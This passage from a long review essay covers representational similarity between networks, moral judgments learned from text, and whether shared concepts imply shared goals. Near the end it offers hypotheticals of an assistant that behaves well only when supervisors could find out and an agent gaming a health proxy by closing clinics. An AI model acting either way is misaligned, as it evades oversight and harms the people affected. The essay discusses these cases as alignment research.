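where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. The logarithm is known as pointwise mutual information. Suppose a kettle is in view at 5% of all moments but at 40% of the moments when a teapot is nearby. The ratio is 8 and its logarithm 2.08. If the two objects appeared independently, the ratio would be 1 and the logarithm 0.

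If a camera and a writer record the same events, with exactly one picture and one description per event, then kettles and teapots occur together equally often in the pictures and in the text. The best image learner and the best text learner therefore have the same table of similarities. To check this, Huh and colleagues calculated similarities between colours from how often they occur together in small photographs. The resulting layout roughly matched those from language models and from human colour perception.

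The argument assumes a one-to-one match between events and recordings, which real data lack. For example, a caption can't convey everything about a solar eclipse, and a photograph can't clearly express a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues therefore expect the representations of language and vision models to match only to the extent that text and images share information. Consistent with this, the match was closer when captions were longer and more detailed.

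### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

Cao and Yamins had already argued informally that harder tasks have fewer solutions, an idea they called the contravariance principle. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned it into theorems about networks that solve the same task.

Their first theorem gives a condition under which weak agreement between two networks implies strong agreement. Two layers agree weakly if weighted sums of one layer's units, plus a constant, reproduce the units of the other. They agree strongly if each unit in one layer matches a single unit in the other, apart from its scale. Weak agreement usually allows a unit in one layer to be a mixture of many units in the other. Many networks use units that output zero when their total input is negative and the input itself when it is positive, so a graph of the output has a corner at zero. Weighted sums can stretch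 and combine such graphs, but they can't move a corner. If two networks agree weakly both before and after a layer of these units, the corners must be in the same places, which forces individual units to match.

This works only for units that the task uses, meaning that some inputs push them past the corner and the next layer depends on them. If a layer has d units and must use at least m of them for the network to reach a given loss, then at least a fraction m/d of its units have a match in the other network. If a task needs 400 units of a 500-unit layer, at least 80% of the layer's units match. A harder task needs more units, so it leaves the networks less freedom to differ.

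The second theorem assumes agreement only in the last compared layer. If neither network has redundant units, all the earlier layers also agree, except for a set of weights that would have zero probability if all weights were equally likely. An approximate version limits how much small errors can grow going back through the layers. If the error can double with each step back, the term that weakens the guarantee grows 64-fold over three layers.

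These theorems are the best theoretical argument so far that the learning rule might not matter, because they describe a network's solution regardless of how the network found it. The five-rule experiment with eight living things is not a counterexample, since its units were linear, with no corners, and the network had 32 of them for a small task. But the theorems assume networks without redundant units, and nobody has shown that large models or brains meet this condition. Yamins and Nayebi also point out that training doesn't make all weights equally likely. They see no immediate reason why training should favour the exceptions to the theorems, but call the effect of learning dynamics an important open question.

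They also distinguish their principle from the Platonic hypothesis. Contravariance predicts close agreement between two solutions to the same task. Huh and colleagues found weaker but surprising agreement between models that learned different tasks, which the theorems don't explain.

### Correcting the scores for chance

Larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons. One is width, the number of units per layer. In the paper's repeat of the original comparison, width ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of picture-caption pairs. By the formula for unrelated systems given earlier, pure noise would have a CKA of about 0.16 at the low end and 0.89 at the high end.

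The other is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so deeper models have more chances of matching well by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions many times and repeating the search for the best pair of layers each time. They took the score τ that at most 5% of the shuffles exceeded, set every score below it to zero, and rescaled each higher score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ). A raw score of 0.93 with a threshold of 0.91 becomes 0.22. They then measured how closely each score followed the language models' ability across 204 pairs of vision and language models.

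| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw scores | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Model size therefore largely explains the growth in overall similarity, but not the growth in shared neighbours. A version of CKA that counts only nearby items showed no agreement after correction, so the models had many neighbours in common but did not place them at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that capable models converge on which items are near each other. They present this as a refinement, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is also not zero, and they describe the result as a lack of evidence for global convergence, not proof of its absence.

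Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation. In their model, each input has a few attributes from a long list that is the same for every network. Each network gives every attribute its own direction and strength. A poodle shares many attributes with a terrier and few with a car, so any network with little noise puts the poodle near the terrier. The distance between them depends on the strengths, which vary with architecture and training. This would fit the earlier experiments in which the learning rule or optimizer changed how strongly a network encoded a feature, though Bangachev and colleagues did not vary the rule separately.

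### From a thousand pairs to 15 million

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the closest 1%, which is a loose standard. In a small collection, a picture of a red sports car and its caption may have the same few other vehicles as neighbours. In a much larger collection, the picture's nearest neighbour in the vision model may be another car in the same pose, while the caption's nearest neighbour in the language model may be a caption about the same make of car. The neighbours then no longer match, even though both are reasonable.

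In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by enlarging the collection to a million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from the web. They compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion weights.

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The ten nearest | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| The single nearest | 0.058 | 0.001 |

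The score stayed stable when the comparison used the nearest 1% instead, which is 150,000 neighbours in the largest collection. Pairs of models that learned from the same kind of data, such as two language models or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The collapse therefore affected comparisons between pictures and text, but not comparisons within one kind of data. Comparisons of text with video and with sound, in collections of up to 100,000 items, showed a similar pattern.

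This also changes how to read the Aristotelian result. Gröger and colleagues used the original 1,024 pairs, so their "local" neighbourhoods were the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues argue that the agreement that survived the correction was the same coarse overlap, and that it disappears in much smaller neighbourhoods. Likewise, with a million pairs, stronger language models no longer agreed better with DINOv2 on the ten nearest neighbours, but they still did on the nearest 1%.

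Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend had continued since 2024, using 55 language models and the original small collection. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted newer models' agreement less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend continued in part when they measured ability by text prediction or a common-sense test. Excluding post-trained models didn't change the result on the reasoning tests. But they kept the vision models fixed, so better vision models might raise the limit.

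Part of their criticism concerns the measure more than the models. When they added several captions for each picture, or several pictures for each caption, the neighbour scores fell. A picture's nearest neighbour was then often another picture with the same caption, which the score handled poorly.

### What vision and language models share

To find out what the remaining agreement consists of, Koepke and colleagues compared 12 language models with vision models on ImageNet photographs, using captions of up to 500 words written by Google's Gemini models. For comparison, they measured the agreement between two vision models, which gave RSA scores of about 0.95 within a model family and 0.82 across families.

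Agreement between vision and language reached 83% to 92% of this yardstick on CKA but only 51% to 58% on RSA. The results differ because a few strong features can dominate a CKA score. The RSA score between vision and language was 0.75 when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each representation, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the weaker ones. The weaker directions weren't just noise, because adding them kept bringing each model closer to its own full representation. Vision models and language models each organized the fine detail consistently, but they organized it differently from each other.

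Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. If missing information were the whole problem, agreement should have kept rising towards the level seen between two vision models. Agreement was highest on how the categories were arranged, but even there the RSA score was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

Coarse agreement between vision and language models therefore holds up well. Their fine agreement is weak, and the evidence that it grows with ability has not held up. Fine agreement is much stronger between models trained on the same kind of data. The high CKA on ImageNet is consistent with the loss of the CKA trend after correction, because models can agree strongly without agreeing more as they improve.

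### Different objectives, different test images

Agreement between vision models depends on their objectives and on the images used to compare them. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) calculated the CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image collections, from everyday objects to medical scans. They tested whether the pairs most alike on one collection were also most alike on another. The average correlation between collections was 0.756, so the ranking of pairs mostly carried over, with large exceptions.

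The training objective had the clearest effect on how well similarities between models carried over from one dataset to another. Similarities among models trained without labels carried over best, and those between classifiers and models trained with captions carried over worst. Architecture had little effect and model size a modest one. Within any single dataset, the models trained with captions were the most alike, whatever their architecture or training data.

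The evidence that the objective matters more than the data is weaker than it seems. All the models trained on the largest datasets learned from captions, and all those trained on the larger version of ImageNet learned to classify, so the study couldn't fully separate the two factors. It also left out models trained on specialized images, and an additional analysis found that less diverse training data noticeably changed how well similarities carried over.

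The claim that strong models are alike also held on only some datasets. Two models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations when the images came from one domain, such as flowers, but many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations on ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain more clues, such as the background, so models can reach the right answer in more ways.

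### Untrained language models

A high score between two trained models may also come from their architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 questions in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.612 between two trained models and 0.864 between two models with random weights. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models (0.592) than for the trained ones (0.435). Usama and Chang conclude that training drives language models apart from a similar starting point, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies.

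The CKA figures don't support so strong a conclusion. Models of this size have well over a thousand units per layer, more than the number of questions, so chance alone can produce high scores. This effect is probably stronger for random networks if they spread their activity over more dimensions. The average for trained networks also obscures large differences between layers, since Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for middle layers.

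The neighbour result is harder to dismiss, because chance would give an overlap of only about 0.006. A likely reason for the higher overlap is that random networks preserve some properties of their input. Questions that share many words or have similar lengths can end up close together in any untrained language model. Shuffling the questions would not reveal this, because it also destroys the shared input, so studies of convergence between language models also need an untrained baseline. Such surface similarities are probably less of a problem when comparing pictures with captions, which have few surface properties in common.

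### One learning rule throughout

Like most of the models in the brain comparisons, these vision and language models learned by gradient descent with backpropagation, so their agreement can't show that a network trained by another rule would develop the same representation. Huh and colleagues raise a related concern, that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may have pushed models towards similar designs, and the widespread use of backpropagation may be an example of this.

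Some of the theory would apply to other learning rules. The argument from co-occurrence describes the best solution to a contrastive objective, and the contravariance theorems describe solutions to a hard task that have no redundant units. Each would apply to any rule that reached the kind of solution it describes, but neither shows that a given rule would reach one.

The scale tests suggest a better experiment than computing the usual single CKA score. Researchers could train one architecture on the same images with backpropagation and with another rule, stop both networks at the same accuracy, and compare their nearest neighbours in a collection of a million pictures. If the two networks agreed as closely as two backpropagation networks with different random starts do, that would be strong evidence that the rule doesn't matter for fine structure. If they agreed only on the nearest 1% (10,000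 pictures), the rule would matter for detail but not for broad categories.

Learning rules that avoid backpropagation don't yet scale to models of this size, so it would be easier to start with optimizers, such as the six that Zhang and colleagues compared.

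## From 2017: human moral judgments learned from human text

Text records what people admire, fear and condemn, as well as facts about ordinary objects. If networks learn both in the same way, training data could give a model its values as well as its concepts. But a network could learn what people condemn without sharing their values. Research since 2017 gives much stronger evidence that networks learn people's moral judgments than that this learning affects their behavior.

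### Stereotypes in word vectors

The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when flowers share a response key with pleasant words, and insects with unpleasant words, than when the pairing is reversed. Psychologists use this difference in speed to detect associations that people might not report. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016, published in *Science* in 2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan looked for the same associations in word vectors computed from text alone.

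A word vector is a list of numbers, here 300, that represents a word. An algorithm called GloVe had computed these vectors from 840 billion words of web text, giving similar vectors to words that tend to appear near the same other words. For each flower and insect, the researchers calculated s, the word's average similarity to 25 pleasant words minus its average similarity to 25 unpleasant ones. The effect size is

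d = (mean s of the flowers − mean s of the insects) / (standard deviation of s over all the flowers and insects).

The gap between the groups also increases the standard deviation, so d cannot exceed 2 when the groups are the same size. For flowers and insects d was 1.50, so whether a word names a flower or an insect accounts for about 56% of the variance in s.

The vectors reproduced every human association that the team tested. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (effect size 1.41), and male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (effect size 1.81). The vectors also matched employment data. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. Caliskan and colleagues warn against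 comparing the effect sizes directly with those from people, because the "subjects" here are words.

### The same text, different algorithms

Caliskan and colleagues repeated all their tests on vectors that another algorithm, word2vec, had learned from Google News. Every effect was again large and statistically significant, and the gender associations of occupations correlated at 0.88 between the two sets of vectors. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one algorithm or one collection of text. Because both changed at once, the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

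Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, varied the algorithm and the text separately. They trained several algorithms on English Wikipedia, then compared GloVe vectors from different kinds of text. The table gives some of the effect sizes, with an asterisk marking those that were not statistically significant.

| Association | GloVe, Wikipedia | CBOW, Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia | GloVe, tweets |
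|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 1.2 |
| Male names career, female names family | 1.75 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics male, arts female | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.30 | −0.2* |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.16 | −0.28* | −0.09* | 1.1 |

For the racial association, the choice of algorithm mattered more than the text. GloVe embeddings showed the association whether they were trained on Wikipedia or on tweets, while CBOW (a version of word2vec) and fastText embeddings trained on Wikipedia did not. For mathematics and the arts, the text mattered more than the algorithm. So the strong form of the claim, that only the data matter, fails even for stereotypes.

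The experiment provides less evidence about learning rules, because the algorithms also have different objectives. GloVe fits a table of how often words occur together, while CBOW predicts a word from its neighbours. FastText builds words from smaller pieces, which Lauscher and Glavaš suggest may make it less sensitive to co-occurrence patterns. The amount of data may also matter. Many of the names are rare, so Wikipedia may not constrain their vectors tightly, and word2vec showed the racial association when trained on the much larger Google News collection.

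Small differences in the table may be noise. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) trained GloVe ten times on the same collection of web text and found that scores on this test varied considerably between runs. Gender associations seem more robust than racial ones. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) found similar patterns of gender bias in GloVe vectors from Wikipedia, the web and Twitter, and in word2vec vectors from Google News.

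### A direction from wrong to right

Stereotypes are associations, and a stronger test is whether a network also represents judgments about what people should do. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for such judgments in BERT. They chose 54 verbs, ranging from "murder" to "congratulate", and put each into questions such as "Should I…?" and "Is it okay to…?". For each verb, they averaged BERT's representations of the questions. They then used principal components analysis to find the direction along which the verbs differed most, which accounted for 26% of the variance. Any other phrase's position along this direction gave its moral score, scaled so that "kill people" scored −1.

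The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with yes-or-no answers from 29 volunteers in Germany and 0.79 with those from 234 online participants in ten countries, so they account for about 60% of the variation in people's answers. The direction also worked in contexts it had not been fitted to. Killing time scored 0.4, for instance. The direction also identified the more acceptable statement in 84% of 966 pairs of short statements, such as one about shooting at a paper target and one about shooting at a person.

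Some scores were far from the online participants' average answers. Eating meat scored −0.6, against their 0.8, and helping old people scored 0.1, against their 0.9. BERT had learned mainly from English books and the English Wikipedia, so Schramowski and colleagues caution that its norms may reflect English-speaking cultures of this century.

A more basic limit is that most of the verbs came from the extremes of an earlier moral ranking. When the team used random verbs instead, the main direction correlated only moderately or not at all with people's answers. So BERT's representations do contain a moral direction, but the researchers needed to know roughly what they were looking for. An older sentence encoder had no single clear direction, so the result also depends on the model.

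Schramowski and colleagues then used the direction to control GPT-2, an early text generator. Before GPT-2 added a word, a filter scored the whole passage with each candidate word added and dropped candidates that took the score below a threshold. With the threshold at zero, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in ten fell from 71% to 31% on prompts that tended to elicit toxic text. BERT's moral knowledge affected behaviour here only because the researchers built the filter to favour high scores. A filter with the opposite rule would have used the same representation to keep the worst candidates.

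### Moral concepts in base models

Recent work finds moral structure in language models before any post-training. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. They used moral foundations theory, which groups moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's activity over short scenarios about it and subtracted the average for scenarios about other concerns or mere conventions. They then checked whether the resulting directions separated Reddit posts according to the concerns people had labelled them with.

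The directions matched the human labels and were already present in the base models. Post-training changed only parts of the structure. Adding one of the directions to a model's activity shifted its moral answers in the expected way, so the answers depend causally on these representations.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) drew moral judgments from base models without human labels. They searched for the set of labels that was most coherent according to the model itself. On two benchmarks of moral judgment, these labels were more accurate than ordinary chatbots' answers, and training on them worked at least as well as training on human labels. Text prediction evidently teaches a model a good deal about morality that its ordinary answers don't show.

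### Preferences and conversations

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closer to measuring values by making models choose. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models over and over which of two they would prefer, swapping the order of the options. They fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

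P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

If this formula predicts choices that were not used to fit it, the choices reflect a consistent ranking. Its predictions were more accurate for larger models. The largest models chose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with 25% for random choices. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

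Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives in each country as a ln N + b, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan. If someone asks GPT-4o directly, its answer may be that it has no such preference.

These results are good evidence that the choices are consistent, but weaker evidence of values. The choices had no consequences, and a model that would decline to rank lives still had to answer "A" or "B". Consistent answers could also come from predicting how a certain kind of character would reply. The free answers are stronger evidence, but they are still responses to questions rather than actions.

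In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied real conversations with Claude instead. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Claude models then labelled the considerations that seemed to guide each response, producing 3,307 distinct values. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate in 98.8% of the cases they checked, though the labelling model belonged to the same family as the models under study.

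Claude expressed helpfulness in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Users' values were far more varied, and the most common, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8%. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because users' values were labeled only when they stated them outright. Claude's values also changed with the topic and the user. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and Claude often responded to a user's appeal to authenticity by expressing authenticity too, but responded to deception with honesty. In 3.0% of conversations, it strongly resisted the user's values.

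The common values resemble Anthropic's training goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness more than they resemble the mixture of values in web text. Post-training is the obvious explanation, but the study included no base models, and people's requests also affect which values the answers express. For example, answers to requests for cover letters mostly express professionalism.

### Whose values models reflect

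Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different developers' models became more similar as the models became more capable, and that the models' political preferences clustered on the left. They suggested overlapping pretraining data as the cause but did not test this explanation. Developers also train their assistants towards similar goals, which could have the same effect.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found nearly the opposite using a questionnaire from moral psychology. Models from most of the major developers differed from one another and from a representative sample of Americans, and the differences grew with capability. Both studies may be right. Across 500 very different outcomes, a few preferences that nearly every model shares can dominate a similarity score, much as a few strong features dominate CKA. A questionnaire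 about moral concerns leaves out most of these shared preferences, so differences in emphasis show up more clearly.

Models' moral judgments also vary with language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave models moral dilemmas in several languages and compared their decisions with native speakers' moral values. A dilemma's moral vocabulary influenced the decision differently in different languages. The connection with native speakers' values was sparse and inconsistent, so a model that answers in Hindi doesn't necessarily answer as Hindi speakers would. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that mostly English training text skews models towards Western values, possibly even when people use them in other languages.

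There were already signs of such differences in word vectors. When Lauscher and Glavaš trained fastText on Wikipedia in seven languages, men were strongly associated with careers in all of them (1.59 to 1.87). The association of men with mathematics was 1.47 in Spanish but reversed in Turkish (−0.88). The algorithm was the same throughout, so the text is the likelier cause, although the editions of Wikipedia also differ greatly in size.

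### From predicting a value to having it

Web text includes writing by campaigners for and against hunting, and by people who return lost wallets or keep them. A model trained to predict this text does best by modelling all these writers and inferring from the context whose words come next. The objective determines the best prediction in every context, but it doesn't single out any of these writers' viewpoints as the model's own.

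Suppose that an opening sentence about a lost wallet leaves a 70% chance that the writer is honest. Honest writers return the wallet 95% of the time, and dishonest writers 25% of the time. The best prediction is a 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 74% chance that the wallet is returned. This number describes a population of writers, not a 74% commitment to honesty, and a different opening sentence would change it.

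The same gap appears in post-trained models. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) distinguishes a model's judgments of what is right, its predictions of what people would do, and its own decisions. Among post-trained versions of OLMo, an open family of language models, the gap between "should" and "would" varied with model size and the kind of post-training, though not uniformly.

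*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared the probability a model gave to the wrong option when it had to act with the probability when it only had to judge. Each scenario contained a temptation and had a twin without it. Averaged over 359 scenarios, a base model gave the wrong option 4.1 percentage points more probability when acting than when judging. The gap was 2.4 points on the twins, so putting the model in the actor's place had an effect even without temptation. The post-trained version, tested on 136 scenarios, had gaps of 8.4 points with temptation and 5.5 without. According to the paper, the two models shouldn't be compared directly, because they were given the scenarios in different formats. The gaps are small, but they remained after post-training.

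Defenders of the data-first view can reply that post-training only has to select values, because the text has already supplied every disposition a developer could want. In the wallet example, when the share of honest writers rises from 70% to 98%, the chance that the wallet is returned rises from 74% to 94%, while the model's knowledge of each kind of writer stays the same. An ideal Bayesian learner would make this shift after seeing evidence that favours honesty by 21 to 1, which a few clear examples could supply. Teaching the concept of honesty from scratch would take far more evidence.

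The findings on base models fit this reply, and so does research on reward models, the networks that score answers during much post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but built from different base models. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "freedom". Across many reward models, the choice of base model had a medium-sized effect on how highly they ranked words for particular values. The preference data therefore did not overwrite the biases from pretraining. But Gemma and Llama also differ in architecture and training recipe, so their pretraining text may not explain all of the difference.

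The reply has two weaknesses. First, web text contains almost every human disposition, so anything a post-trained model does can be attributed to the text, and the reply then predicts very little. Second, it would predict more if it specified which disposition a given set of examples will select, but the examples often don't determine this. Suppose every post-training example shows an assistant refusing to forge a signature. An assistant that cares about the victim fits these examples perfectly, and so does one that avoids whatever its supervisors punish. The two would act differently only when no supervisor could find out. The balance of such characters in the pretraining text might decide which one training produces, and researchers have since tested this by changing that text. The objective or the learning rule might also decide it.

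## Does sharing human concepts lead to sharing human goals?

A network that predicts human text well has probably learned what people mean by help, harm, promises and theft, and it may relate these concepts to one another much as people do. Some researchers think such a network is already close to sharing human goals, while others think it could have almost any goals.

### Concepts that many learners share

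The hopeful view draws on the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) presents this as a claim about the physical world, that for most systems a short summary contains all the information relevant to things far away. To predict how a tank of gas will affect the machine around it, an engineer needs the gas's temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. Any learner that has to predict the machine, whether a brain or an artificial network, has a reason to find those three quantities.

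Wentworth adds that these summaries are also what people care about, which he calls the inputs to human values. Parents, for example, care about their children's safety but not about the positions of the molecules in their children's bodies. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay on the hypothesis's implications, gives the most hopeful reading. If the hypothesis holds in a very strong sense, a system that learns without labels might find a simple representation of human values. The essay calls this "alignment by default", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend.

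In a comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, one reader distinguishes the weaker claim that the world offers useful concepts from the stronger claim that it offers only one natural set. Only the stronger claim guarantees that people and machines end up with the same concepts, and the reader doubts that claim because rival scientific schools can describe the same phenomenon differently. Comparisons of vision and language models also fit the weaker claim better, since these models agree on broad categories much more than on fine detail. Differences in detail could matter a great deal. For example, if an agent's closest concept to health is the absence of recorded illness, it would agree with people about most patients, but it could also meet its goal by closing the clinics that keep the records.

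### Viteri's argument that goals converge too

Wentworth's claim concerns the inputs to values, but Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that values themselves may converge. He uses "nurture" to mean training data and procedure, and "nature" to mean transistors, gradient descent and the transformer architecture. He expects nurture to matter more than nature in a sufficiently capable AI.

Viteri starts from the observation that accurate networks tend to form the same concepts, such as detectors for curves in images. He attributes this to functionality, arguing that few possible minds work well, so the ones that do resemble one another. He then argues that values are built out of concepts. An AI that wants to maximize paperclips needs a concept of a paperclip, and its goal is a kind of pointer to that concept. He sees no reason why the selection that made the concepts predictable would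 not also apply to the choice of pointer.

Viteri expects, for example, that if octopuses had invented the transformer, they would by then have had reasonably human values, because they would also have needed computers, chip factories and global supply chains. These take cooperation on a huge scale, and cooperation gets harder as groups grow. Suppose that a single defector ruins a joint project and that each participant is 99% reliable. The project then succeeds 90% of the time with ten participants, 37% of the time with a hundred, and almost never with a thousand. A civilization that solves this problem has learned to cooperate in ever larger groups, which he compares to the moral progress people make when they extend their concern to more and more others.

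### Almost any goal with the same knowledge

The opposing argument is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds, with some caveats, that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. An accurate model of the world is part of intelligence, so a system could understand human welfare better than any doctor and still want only to make paperclips.

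The orthogonality thesis has a precursor in David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. One way to reject the thesis is to hold that moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, which would make a very intelligent agent with monstrous goals impossible. Without a claim like that, it is hard to deny. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, while Viteri's argument is about which minds training is likely to produce. Viteri and Bostrom could both be right if minds with great knowledge and strange goals are possible but rare.

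Whether models that share human concepts but not human goals are rare depends on how a model's goals are selected from its concepts. Training a model to predict text corrects its concepts, since a model that confuses paperclips with staples makes bad predictions about office supplies. But it puts no comparable pressure on the model's goals, because a model can predict both honest and dishonest writers without sharing the goals of either.

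Cooperation puts pressure on goals, but mainly towards keeping agreements. Viteri concedes that a civilization devoted to paperclips could coordinate extremely well internally, and that he still needs to show that cooperation implies human values and that human values imply cooperation. He also expects AI to become able to destroy people well before much of this selection has happened, which is why he works on alignment despite his long-run optimism. So even if he is right about octopuses, the first AI systems people build will get their goals mostly from training.

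### Two agents that agree on everything except what to do

Two agents can share the same concepts and have opposite goals. For example, two agents managing a town's water supply might both represent each possible action by two numbers, how much it helps the residents and how much it harms them. The first agent scores an action as help minus harm, and the second as harm minus help.

| Action | Help | Harm | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
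|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the filter | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Flush the pipes at noon | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty waste into the reservoir | 0 | 5 | −5 | 5 |

The first agent repairs the filter and the second poisons the water, but their representations are identical, so the distance between any two actions is the same for both agents. For example, repairing the filter and emptying the waste are 6.4 apart. RSA and CKA, which compare such distances or similarities, both give a perfect score of 1, as do linear prediction and the overlap of nearest neighbours.

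These measures compare the agents' representations but not their readouts, which here are the weights (1, −1) for one agent and (−1, 1) for the other. Recording more of the activity would not reveal this difference, though watching a single choice would. If a researcher also recorded the unit that holds each agent's score, repairing the filter would give the pattern (4, 0, 4) in the first agent and (4, 0, −4) in the second. The difference in score between any two actions would have the same size in both agents but the opposite sign, so all the distances would still match and the measures would still show perfect similarity.

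The two goals are equally hard to learn. Suppose both agents start with readout weights of zero, keep their features fixed, and learn by gradient descent from rewards of opposite sign. Each update to one agent's readout is then the exact negative of the other's.

### Proofs that similarity leaves the readout open

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a general version of this point while studying how to predict whether training a language model on one kind of data will help it with another. Engineers often guess from how similar the model's representations of the two kinds of data are. Sweeney instead compares how each kind would change the model's output layer.

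His proof uses two tasks that share one network and the same test inputs, so their representations are identical. One task uses, say, the first ten labels of a shared output layer, and the other uses the next ten. Each task produces errors only at its own labels, so the two tasks change separate sets of output weights and the similarity between their updates is 0, while the similarity between a task's updates and themselves is 1. A measure that uses only representations receives the same input whether it compares the two tasks or compares one task with itself, so it must give the same answer. No formula can therefore convert a CKA or RSA score into the similarity of the updates.

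Sweeney also found the problem in practice. When prompts shared a fixed opening and differed only in the word that served as the label, the model's activity was the same for every task. Measures based on activity identified the best source of training data 20% of the time, no better than chance, while his measure identified it 66.7% of the time.

The result concerns learning transfer, not values, and Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is always uninformative. His own measure would also fail to distinguish the two water managers, because it averages squared products of gradients and so counts a gradient and its exact opposite as the same.

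A network's representation may not reveal its goal, even if the network solves its task perfectly. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every perfect solution of a linear network with one hidden layer, regardless of the learning rule that found it. Many of these solutions allow almost any representation. In one, the hidden activity for a set of items formed the outline of an elephant, yet the network placed every item correctly in a hierarchy. The same representation can also support different functions.

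The freedom disappears among solutions with the smallest total squared weights. There, the data determine the table of similarities between inputs, and it is

XᵀVSVᵀX,

where X holds the inputs, V describes which input patterns matter, and S describes how strongly they matter. A third table, U, describes what outputs these patterns should produce, and it doesn't appear in the formula. Reversing every target, so that the network must seek what it previously had to avoid, changes only the sign of U. Even in these most constrained networks, two opposite goals lead to the same RSA table.

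None of this is a defect in the measures when researchers use them as intended. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes that RSA and CKA were never meant to establish that two systems work by the same mechanism.

### Whether human-like concepts make human values easier to learn

Shared concepts could still make human goals easier to learn. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) calls representing the world in the same way a precursor to expressing common values. For example, a chemist and an alchemist would struggle to learn from each other because they divide up the world differently.

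Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Some volunteers rated how similar the actions were, and others scored each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness.

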